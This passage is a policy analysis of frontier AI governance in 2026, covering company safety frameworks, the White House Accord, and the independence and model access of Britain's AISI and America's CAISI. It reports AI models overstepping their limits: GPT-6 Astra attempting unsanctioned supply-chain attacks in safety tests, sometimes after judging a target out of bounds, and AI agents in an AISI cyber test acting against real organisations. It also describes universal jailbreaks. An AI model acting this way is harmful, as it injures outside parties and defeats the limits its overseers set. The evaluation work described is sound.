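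A published safety framework may still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for doing so. The frameworks scored low, though Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in such a young field. Vague wording is a greater problem for governments, because it made it hard to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

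The Seoul text places no obligations on companies that never signed it, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both joined a separate pledge, made by 17 Chinese companies in December 2024 through a state-backed industry alliance, to assess the safety of their models before releasing them. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of 13 Chinese developers in which only three had published the results of their risk evaluations.

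The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest independent grading of company practice. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available by 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had not published a framework more than a year after the deadline.

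The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and a few indicators give companies credit for sharing its views, such as by endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The overall grades therefore partly reflect opinion, but some of the underlying findings are factual. OpenAI acknowledged in the institute's survey that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The reviewers could not determine who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement. xAI had published a framework, as it promised in Seoul, but the reviewers found no procedure in it linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

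### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The company tried to bind itself by promising to pause the development of its models if its safety measures were inadequate, whatever its competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company cited collective action problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back but nobody gains by holding back alone. A developer that pauses while its rivals continue may lose customers and staff, and the dangerous ability may become available a few months later anyway. It might then have less influence over how the rest of the industry handles the risk.

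The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could equally have made it in September 2023, when it already had competitors. By 2026 the company was much closer to having to act on its promise. In May 2025 it had switched on stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds. The promise to pause became harder to keep as such models got closer, like the promise not to build dams in Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

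Anthropic owed nobody a penalty if it weakened its safety policy, unlike Schelling's house buyer, who would forfeit money if he paid more than his stated limit. METR had helped to develop the policy but had no power to stop the company from changing it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions, including four released after the February 2026 version. Frequent revision makes sense when the science is changing quickly, but it also means that Anthropic could rewrite a rule before it applied, so the policy could not restrain the company against its will.

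Critics noticed Anthropic's change. METR's policy director worried that without clear thresholds, the danger could increase gradually, with no obvious point at which to stop. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers asked Anthropic to reverse the change, but the company kept first place in the institute's ranking and the same C+ it had received the previous winter. The grade covers many other practices, some of which may have improved, but the reputational penalty does not look severe.

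One reason may be that its main competitors had retreated too. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases making them depend on what competitors did. Customers who want to punish a developer for lowering its standards need another developer that has kept them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the findings as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

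By July 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on identical terms that everyone could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it ended. The conditions would solve the collective action problem if they were met, but no developer can meet them alone, so the endorsements do not currently commit the companies to anything.

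Anthropic at least announced its change of policy, whereas a company that had never published a promise could have abandoned the idea unnoticed. But the announcement would have been little help to a government that was counting on the pause. Such a government had no vote on the change and could only have looked for another way to stop a dangerous model.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord of September 2026. All but xAI had signed both earlier pledges, and xAI had signed only the one in Seoul. Amazon and Microsoft had signed both but did not sign the Accord, although Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Like the earlier pledges, the Accord covers only companies that chose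 to sign it.

Recent accidents seem to have influenced the Accord's wording. The companies promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or access them in unintended ways. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links this promise to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had reached outside systems during testing. In other respects the Accord required less than the Seoul commitments. It had no deadline, did not require a published framework and contained no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

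The Accord's main addition was outside auditing, but each company may choose its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not provide for a common or government-appointed auditor, or for a single testing method. The companies instead said they would meet to "establish standards and best practices", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

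Such meetings could help with the problem Anthropic described, because companies that adopt the same safeguards together need not fear losing ground to one another. But competitors who agree on how to run their businesses may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings could raise this concern, and report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

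On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates for some of the promised controls. CNA (2026) reported the dates from a White House statement, which lists SpaceX instead of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI.

| Control | Promise signed on 29 September | Milestone set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
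| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates improve the pledge on the first of the four tests, its content. In October nobody could have said whether a company without an auditor was breaking the pledge or had not started looking for one. From 1 January 2027 a company without an auditor will have missed a deadline. The board review is less definite, because the companies will only "aim" to hold it. The promise of minimum standards also means little until somebody publishes the minimum. If each company writes its own, all six could meet the deadline with standards that have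 almost nothing in common.

The companies may also get better at finding problems, since they will have to pay for a team and an auditor. How much better depends partly on whether the auditor can test a model before release or see records of its training, which the White House statement, as CNA reports it, leaves open. The companies also had only four weeks to hire an auditor. Few outsiders know frontier models well, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to pick an auditor who will not cause trouble. Zhang and colleagues cite Schuett's argument that developers have strong incentives to comply only superficially because pausing development is so costly. The government will be no better at finding problems itself, because the milestones give officials no access to the models.

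The Accord improves checkability only slightly. Outsiders will be able to see whether each company announces a process for its internal controls on time. They may not learn what the auditor finds, because the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board and the companies have not promised to publish them. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they had done to meet each part of it. For the Accord, that report would have been due by the end of March 2027. Adding one would cost the companies little compared with the audits.

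The milestones do not constrain companies. There is no penalty for missing them, and Trump had told reporters when he signed the Accord that AI companies should police themselves. Further meetings with the task force might put some pressure on companies, whose representatives would have to explain missed deadlines in person. But if a signatory still has no auditor on 1 January, officials will have to choose between criticising the company and keeping quiet about a failure that would embarrass the White House too.

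## Government research and advisory bodies without legal powers

The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord will report to the companies' boards, so a government that wants an independent assessment of a frontier model needs its own scientists to test it. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI employ such scientists, but neither can order a developer to hand over a model, fix a fault or postpone a release.

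A body without legal powers can still give the government technical knowledge that it would otherwise have to get from the companies. In July 2026 AISI reported that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Ministers can use these estimates to judge roughly how long they have to prepare after a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model. A developer could make the same comparison, but it would have a commercial interest in the result.

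Published findings also let outsiders compare a developer's claims with someone else's measurements. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on two years of tests. AISI's evaluators found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. However, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute was careful not to present the report as policy recommendations.

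AISI also advises ministers directly, as it did in a letter to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, but ministers are free to ignore its advice. Under the four tests, a research body adds to a government's capacity and, if it publishes its findings, to checkability. It adds constraint only indirectly, when a published finding makes it embarrassing for ministers to do nothing.

### The parts of independence

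A research body's findings are more credible if nobody with a stake in them can change them. The body's independence depends on who appoints its head, sets its remit, controls its budget and decides what it publishes, so it can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

If a minister can dismiss the body's head at will, the head may write reports to suit the minister without being asked. Government control of the remit is harder to notice. The government can avoid bad news by leaving a risk off the evaluators' list, even if they are completely honest about every risk they study. Budget cuts can weaken a body gradually, and ministers can explain them more easily than a dismissal. Publication matters most to outsiders, who cannot judge findings that stay inside government.

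A testing body needs some independence from the companies it tests, as well as from ministers. American car safety officials can buy the cars they crash-test from a dealer, but AISI cannot buy a model that its developer has not released. Even if nobody could dismiss its director or cut its budget, AISI would still need the developer's cooperation to test that model.

### AISI

The British government's Foundation Model Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It also has priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* says the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last more than three years at the current rate.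 Funding for that long makes it easier to hire people and plan research, although a later government could still reduce it.

The government chooses the institute's director without a vote in Parliament. Recent leaders have moved between AISI and the government it advises. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, left for a senior AI post in the department that then housed the institute, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. His interim successor, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ and returned there in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The current director, Henry de Zoete, was the prime minister's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024 and helped set up the institute. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, states that he advised the science department on investment and AI until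 the month he took over.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister thanked her for building up AISI and for establishing AI Growth Zones across the country. An evaluator who also advises the prime minister can warn him quickly, but Leung was also helping to promote the industry whose products her colleagues tested. There is no evidence that this influenced any finding, but no rule kept the two jobs apart, so the arrangement relied on her judgement.

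Ministers also control the remit. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute through a written statement, without a vote. He told Parliament that its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). It would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would gain a criminal misuse team working with the Home Office. Kyle said these had always been the team's priorities, but the 2023 founding paper had listed bias and manipulation among the harms for evaluators to examine.

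AISI's remit narrowed less in practice than the statement suggested. The institute has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, why models flatter their users and how much AI raises workers' productivity. Its scientists seem to have kept some freedom to choose what they study, though a minister could presumably remove that freedom as easily as Kyle changed the institute's name.

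In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) shows that responsibility for AI strategy and for the civil service's use of AI also moved there. The department that wants officials to adopt AI faster therefore also employs the people who test whether AI is safe. The old department had the same conflict because it promoted AI as a source of economic growth.

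The move may have been more disruptive than a simple change of address. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI is vulnerable to this because many of its staff took a pay cut to join and could return to better-paid work at an AI company.

AISI's record is strongest on publication. It published at least five reports and updates in October 2026. It has also published an account of its own mistakes. In the summer of 2026, its staff discovered that AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and later published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved as it did. An institute that published only what suited the government would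 probably have kept the incident quiet. But no statute gives AISI's scientists the final decision on publication, so the record shows how AISI and its ministers have behaved so far but doesn't guarantee that they will continue to do so.

### CAISSI

The American institute has about an eighth of AISI's budget, and its leadership has been less stable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of CAISI's parent institute in the Commerce Department has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

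CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and by August members of Congress were asking why. It was still working with the British in July, when AISI published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. American scientists may have continued testing, but the public could no longer read the results. The halt therefore made the American strategy harder to check, even if it did not reduce the government's knowledge.

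CAISSI's reporting lines have also become unclear. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An earlier account, which CNA relayed in October, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. Both accounts rest on anonymous sources.

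Critics of moving CAISI closer to the White House fear that the White House could tone down or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Others think the small office has little influence in the Commerce Department, and that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions.

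There is some case for placing an institute close to political leaders. CAISSI has a part in the administration's framework for testing models before release, and a finding that reaches the president's advisers in time is more useful than an excellent report that nobody senior reads. AISI's supporters could say the same about its move to the Cabinet Office. But the British government announced that move in an official notice, and AISI has continued to publish. When CAISSI sends an unpublished finding to the White House, outsiders cannot tell whether officials acted on it, ignored it or had it rewritten.

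The extra money had not arrived by November, when the Associated Press still gave the budget as $10 million. OpenAI has joined the calls for more funding, which is unusual for a company whose products the centre tests. OpenAI may want a competent government tester or prefer a research centre to a regulator.

### From a finding to its consequences

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, before its public release, although the institute had no legal powers to back its findings. OpenAI began the rollout on 3 September, and AISI published its report 25 days later.

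The test followed several incidents in which AI models had attacked real systems during security exercises. Some of these were supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target relies on. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested how often OpenAI's models would do this without permission. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a model had a difficult security challenge to solve, its earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. The instructions named the systems the model was allowed to attack. Other AI models simulated everything outside those systems, so no real system was at risk. The team ran each scenario five times.

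Astra tried to insert malicious code into outside software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, tested on fewer scenarios, never did. The team then added a sentence to the ten scenarios that had most often provoked the behaviour, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. This clearer instruction reduced the number of attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

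These percentages do not measure how often the public version of Astra would attack somebody, because AISI switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block attacks and designed the scenarios to provoke them. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. But some runs ended before the model finished what it was attempting, so the true rate in these scenarios could be higher. Comparing the models is more informative than any single percentage, because all of them faced the same kind of test.

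That comparison contradicted OpenAI's own account. At launch OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning more likely to act as its developers intended. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that in one of its tests Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results may be correct, since a model can stay within its limits in one setting and exceed them in another. But a customer who had seen only OpenAI's figures would have had no reason to suspect that the newer model could be worse.

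Socket, a software security company, points out that the launch announcement left out the unfavourable independent results. But OpenAI described them in the system card, a longer technical document published alongside the model. Readers of the system card could therefore learn about the problem on the first day, though they had to wait for AISI's report to see the full method and its limits.

AISI could tell OpenAI and ministers what it had found, publish the evidence and recommend stronger defences, such as isolating models from real networks and monitoring what they do. It could not delay the release, require a second test with the filters on or make OpenAI mention the result in its announcement. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards because of the test, but the public saw only the finished product and cannot tell whether it did.

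AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The typical attempt took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI cautioned that the models ran without their usual safeguards, that nobody was defending the network, and that an error in its setup gave the models a better starting position than intended.

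AISI published the result on 1 December 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, responded by urging British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. It told them to take old systems offline and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that the prime minister had received the findings before he spoke publicly about AI control on 30 November.

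The government could act quickly because it needed no power over OpenAI to advise potential victims. OpenAI, which had released the model two weeks earlier, replied that AISI had tested an earlier version and that the public one had stronger protections. A research body can help a country defend itself against a model even when it can't influence the model's release. Such advice works best for risks that organisations can reduce themselves. A hospital can disconnect an old server after a warning, but it can do much less about a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon.

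### Do developers tell more to a body without powers?

One argument for leaving AISI without legal powers is that developers will be more candid with it. A regulator that learns of a serious flaw may fine the company or order it to stop, while a research institute offers free expert help and cannot impose penalties.

AISI's working relationships with companies fit this argument. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, its staff attack a company's model, share what they find, and hear back about how the company has tried to fix the problems. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. When AISI tested Astra, OpenAI let it read the model's full chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it acts. From this, the team learned that Astra sometimes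 attacked a target after classifying it as out of bounds. AISI has also tested internal systems that outsiders would not normally see, which some companies use to monitor their own models.

AISI does not seem to have lost its relationship with OpenAI by publishing the unflattering report on Astra. Two months later, AISI published tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI had wanted to punish the institute, it could easily have withheld that version.

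This evidence shows that AISI receives valuable information, but not that it receives more than a regulator would. Nobody has been able to compare the two because Britain has no frontier AI regulator. AISI also cannot know what companies have chosen not to show it. Former employees of AI companies told British MPs that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and the risk of losing money discouraged staff from raising concerns, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. AISI's friendly relations with companies do not remove those pressures, and it may never hear about problems that employees are afraid to raise with their own managers.

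AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, and Mint reports that they voice concerns about new AI systems behind closed doors. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of a flaw could help an attacker, but this arrangement means that a company can be completely open with AISI while voters, customers and most members of Parliament learn nothing.

In 2025 Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected to AISI's approach, arguing that safety evaluation must be insulated from industry partnerships. An institute that depends on a developer for access to its next model may soften a finding or delay a report to avoid offence, perhaps without anyone deciding to do so. The Astra report is evidence against this, but it is only one case. Good relations with a developer also do not guarantee access. In autumn 2026 AISI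 went without access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported, despite its long-standing arrangements with the company.

Aviation offers better evidence on candour because a regulator and a research body work side by side. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted pilots to report near misses but recognised that they would hesitate to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected the reports and removed the names. The FAA usually waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot promptly reports them to NASA.

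The aviation reporting scheme supports the idea that people speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. However, pilots also report because doing so protects them from FAA penalties, and that protection would be worthless if the FAA could not impose any. The scheme therefore supports keeping testers separate from enforcers, as the MPs' committee proposes with its plan for a separate AI regulator, but gives little support for having no enforcer.

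### Two advisers with a statute but no power to enforce

Parliament can give a body a statutory basis without giving it the power to issue orders. Britain has done this for economic forecasting and climate policy.

In May 2010 George Osborne, the new chancellor of the exchequer, created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to produce the official forecasts that chancellors had previously controlled. It began as an interim body inside the Treasury, with no statutory basis. Within weeks it brought forward the release of its employment forecasts to just before prime minister's questions, where David Cameron used the figures against the opposition. Critics accused the OBR of doing the government a favour, and its dependence on the Treasury made the accusation plausible, whether or not it was true.

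The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 made the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) permanent. The Act requires at least two forecasts a year, gives the OBR complete discretion over how it performs its duties, and entitles it to the government information it reasonably needs. The chancellor appoints the chair, but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss them. The OBR still cannot stop a budget or recommend a different one.

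In September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been UK chancellor for less than three weeks, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). The OBR had offered to update its draft forecast, but he did not ask it to. The law allowed this because it required two forecasts a year, not one for every large announcement. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to buy government bonds. Kwarteng lost his job within weeks.

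The tax cuts and risky borrowing by pension funds also contributed to the crisis, so it is hard to say how much of it the missing forecast caused. But investors expected an OBR forecast and treated its absence as a bad sign. The OBR's long record of publication helped lenders notice that something was wrong, and they could punish the chancellor in a way the OBR could not.

Parliament then closed the gap with the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which requires the Treasury to ask for an OBR assessment before the government announces tax or spending measures above a set size, except for temporary measures in an emergency. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee and produce the assessment anyway, although a future chancellor could still ignore it.

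The Climate Change Committee has been a statutory body since the Climate Change Act 2008 created it to advise on carbon budgets, which are five-year limits on the UK's greenhouse gas emissions, and to report annually to Parliament on progress. Ministers must reply to the annual report, and they must publish their reasons if they set a carbon budget that differs from the committee's recommendation. In 2021 they accepted its advice on the sixth budget, but in 2023 Rishi Sunak's government postponed the ban on new petrol cars, and the committee could only say that the change would make the UK's targets harder to meet.

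The climate act also places duties on ministers themselves, which other people can enforce. In 2022 and 2024, campaign groups persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting its carbon budgets were unlawful. But the act did not stop ministers from leaving the committee without a permanent chair for about two years after 2023. The act could also be repealed, as the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025. She would need a majority in Parliament, whereas Kyle needed only a written statement to change AISI's remit.

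The table compares the controls on all four bodies.

| | AISI | CAISSI | OBR | Climate Change Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | Government chooses | Administration chooses | Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | UK ministers and the devolved governments |
| Remit | Ministers can change it by announcement | Administration can change it | Set by statute | Set by statute |
| Budget | About £66 million a year, from the government | About $10 million a year, from the government | Treasury provides it | UK and devolved governments provide it |
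| Publication | Regular, with no statutory guarantee | Halted by August 2026 | At least two forecasts a year, by law | Annual progress report, by law |

Ministers control the money in every case, so a statute does not free an adviser from them completely. It mainly protects the remit and the duty to publish, which the British and American governments have changed most easily at their AI institutes. A similar act for AISI could require it to publish its findings on a fixed schedule and oblige ministers to explain in public why they rejected its advice. Ministers would then find it harder to ignore a warning quietly, though the consequences might be less severe than they were for Kwarteng. Lenders had money at stake in the missing forecast and reacted within days, while few people would lose money immediately over a missing AI test report.

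More fundamentally, an act modelled on the OBR's would not oblige private companies, most of them American, to share their models and training records, which AISI needs. The OBR can do its job because most of the information it needs belongs to the government, and the 2011 act gives it a right to see that information.

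## Testing access that depends on goodwill

AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access. That access has several parts, and a developer can grant some while refusing others, though ministers and journalists usually speak of the institute as having access or losing it.

Testers' access depends partly on which version of the model they get. Developers keep changing a model until they release it, and often afterwards. Testing an early version leaves time to fix what the testers find, but the results may not describe the product people eventually use. OpenAI raised this concern about AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra.

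Evaluators need time before release because serious tests are slow. The 12 attempts in AISI's Zero Energy exercise took about 15 hours each, so running them one after another would have taken more than a week. Evaluators can run attempts side by side, but they also have to design the tests, check what happened and give the developer a chance to respond. With only two or three days, they could do little more than run tests they had already automated.

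Evaluators also need to know whether the developer will switch off the model's safeguards for them. Tests with the safeguards on measure how hard the product is to misuse, and any customer can attempt them once the model is on sale. Evaluators usually need the developer's help to test the model without safeguards and measure what it would do for somebody who had stolen it or found a way around its filters.

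The last part of testing access is the right to publish. If a developer allows every kind of test but can veto the report, it can keep the findings from everyone except ministers.

### The promise of 2023

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street and agreed to give the government early access to their newest models, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025). The following month Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that the three companies would provide "early or priority access". Because of the "or", a company could arguably meet this commitment by giving officials access first on release day, but no earlier.

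At the Bletchley Park summit on 2 November 2023, a larger group of companies and governments reached a similar understanding to work together on testing new models before and after release. The summit chair recorded this in a statement that created no legal duties and did not settle which version the testers would receive, how early they would receive it, whether the safeguards would be off or who could publish the results.

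In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers, including OpenAI and Meta, had not given AISI access before release, although Google DeepMind had provided some. Developers mostly responded with practical objections. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country, and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Neither man said that his company had broken its promise, and a breach would have been hard to prove because the promise was loosely worded.

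Access then improved without any new law. By January 2025 AISI had tested 16 models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, some before release. ПульсХаб adds that AISI rarely published its results or said whether the companies had acted on them. By April 2026 AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, as Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

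Developers evidently found AISI's testing useful, or at least tolerable. But Clegg's answer pointed to a weakness that remained after two good years. An American company dealing with two governments has strong reasons to put its own first.

### September and October 2026

In June the US government showed that it could cut off foreign users. It temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. In August the same newspaper reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. British officials were therefore already worried when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1.

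| Date in 2026 | Event | Who has vouched for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations only | Anthropic, in its announcement |
| September | AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledges to MPs that AISI lacks access to the model | De Zoete, in a published letter |
| Reported 24 September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials have reviewed them | Unnamed sources, including a senior US official; an unnamed British official the next day |
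| Reported 11 October | The White House drops the request | The Telegraph; no named American official |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in a speech |

Britain was not alone in lacking access to Mythos 5.1. De Zoete's letter, which The Tribune quotes, said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that the European Union's cyber security agency, ENISA, had no access and had only just begun testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

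Anthropic's reason is much less certain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states as fact that Anthropic withheld the model because of the White House request. Some officials in London suspected this at the time, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed it publicly. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a government review, yet AISI was allowed to test it. Either American policy had hardened since then or Anthropic had made a different choice.

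The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. The senior US official who spoke to Politico said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September, which is consistent with that policy if American testers had finished with the model first. On this account, the White House wanted to test first and did not mean to exclude Britain permanently. That may make little difference to pre-deployment testing, because if the American review ends on release day, AISI gets the model too late.

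*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. AISI could at least try publicly sold models as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to approved partners.

The evidence that access was restored is thinner than the headlines of 12 October suggested. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the Telegraph's story, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The only model Narayan named was made by Google, which was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The Indian Express quotes him as confident about the others "as a consequence of the conversations we've had",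 but he did not point to a signed agreement. Firmer evidence came on 1 December, when AISI published results from testing a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which showed that OpenAI, at least, was sharing models again.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the gap between the two newspaper reports. Narayan's speech came 41 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, and the public does not know when the White House made its request or withdrew it.

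British MPs also had trouble following events. On 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the withheld model in the Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security and could also help to reduce them, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Two days earlier the chair of the business committee had complained to de Zoete that a meeting requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). De Zoete's letter confirmed the missing access only after Anthropic and the Financial Times had made it public.

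### Dependence and leverage

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". According to The Next Web's summary, he argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. American officials may therefore see a British-led network of testing institutes that depend on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

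The September request supports him. As far as anyone has reported, the White House did not need a new law or a court order, and it made no public announcement. In 2024 AISI needed only the goodwill of developers, but two years later it also needed that of the US government, which could interrupt testing even if a developer wanted to go ahead.

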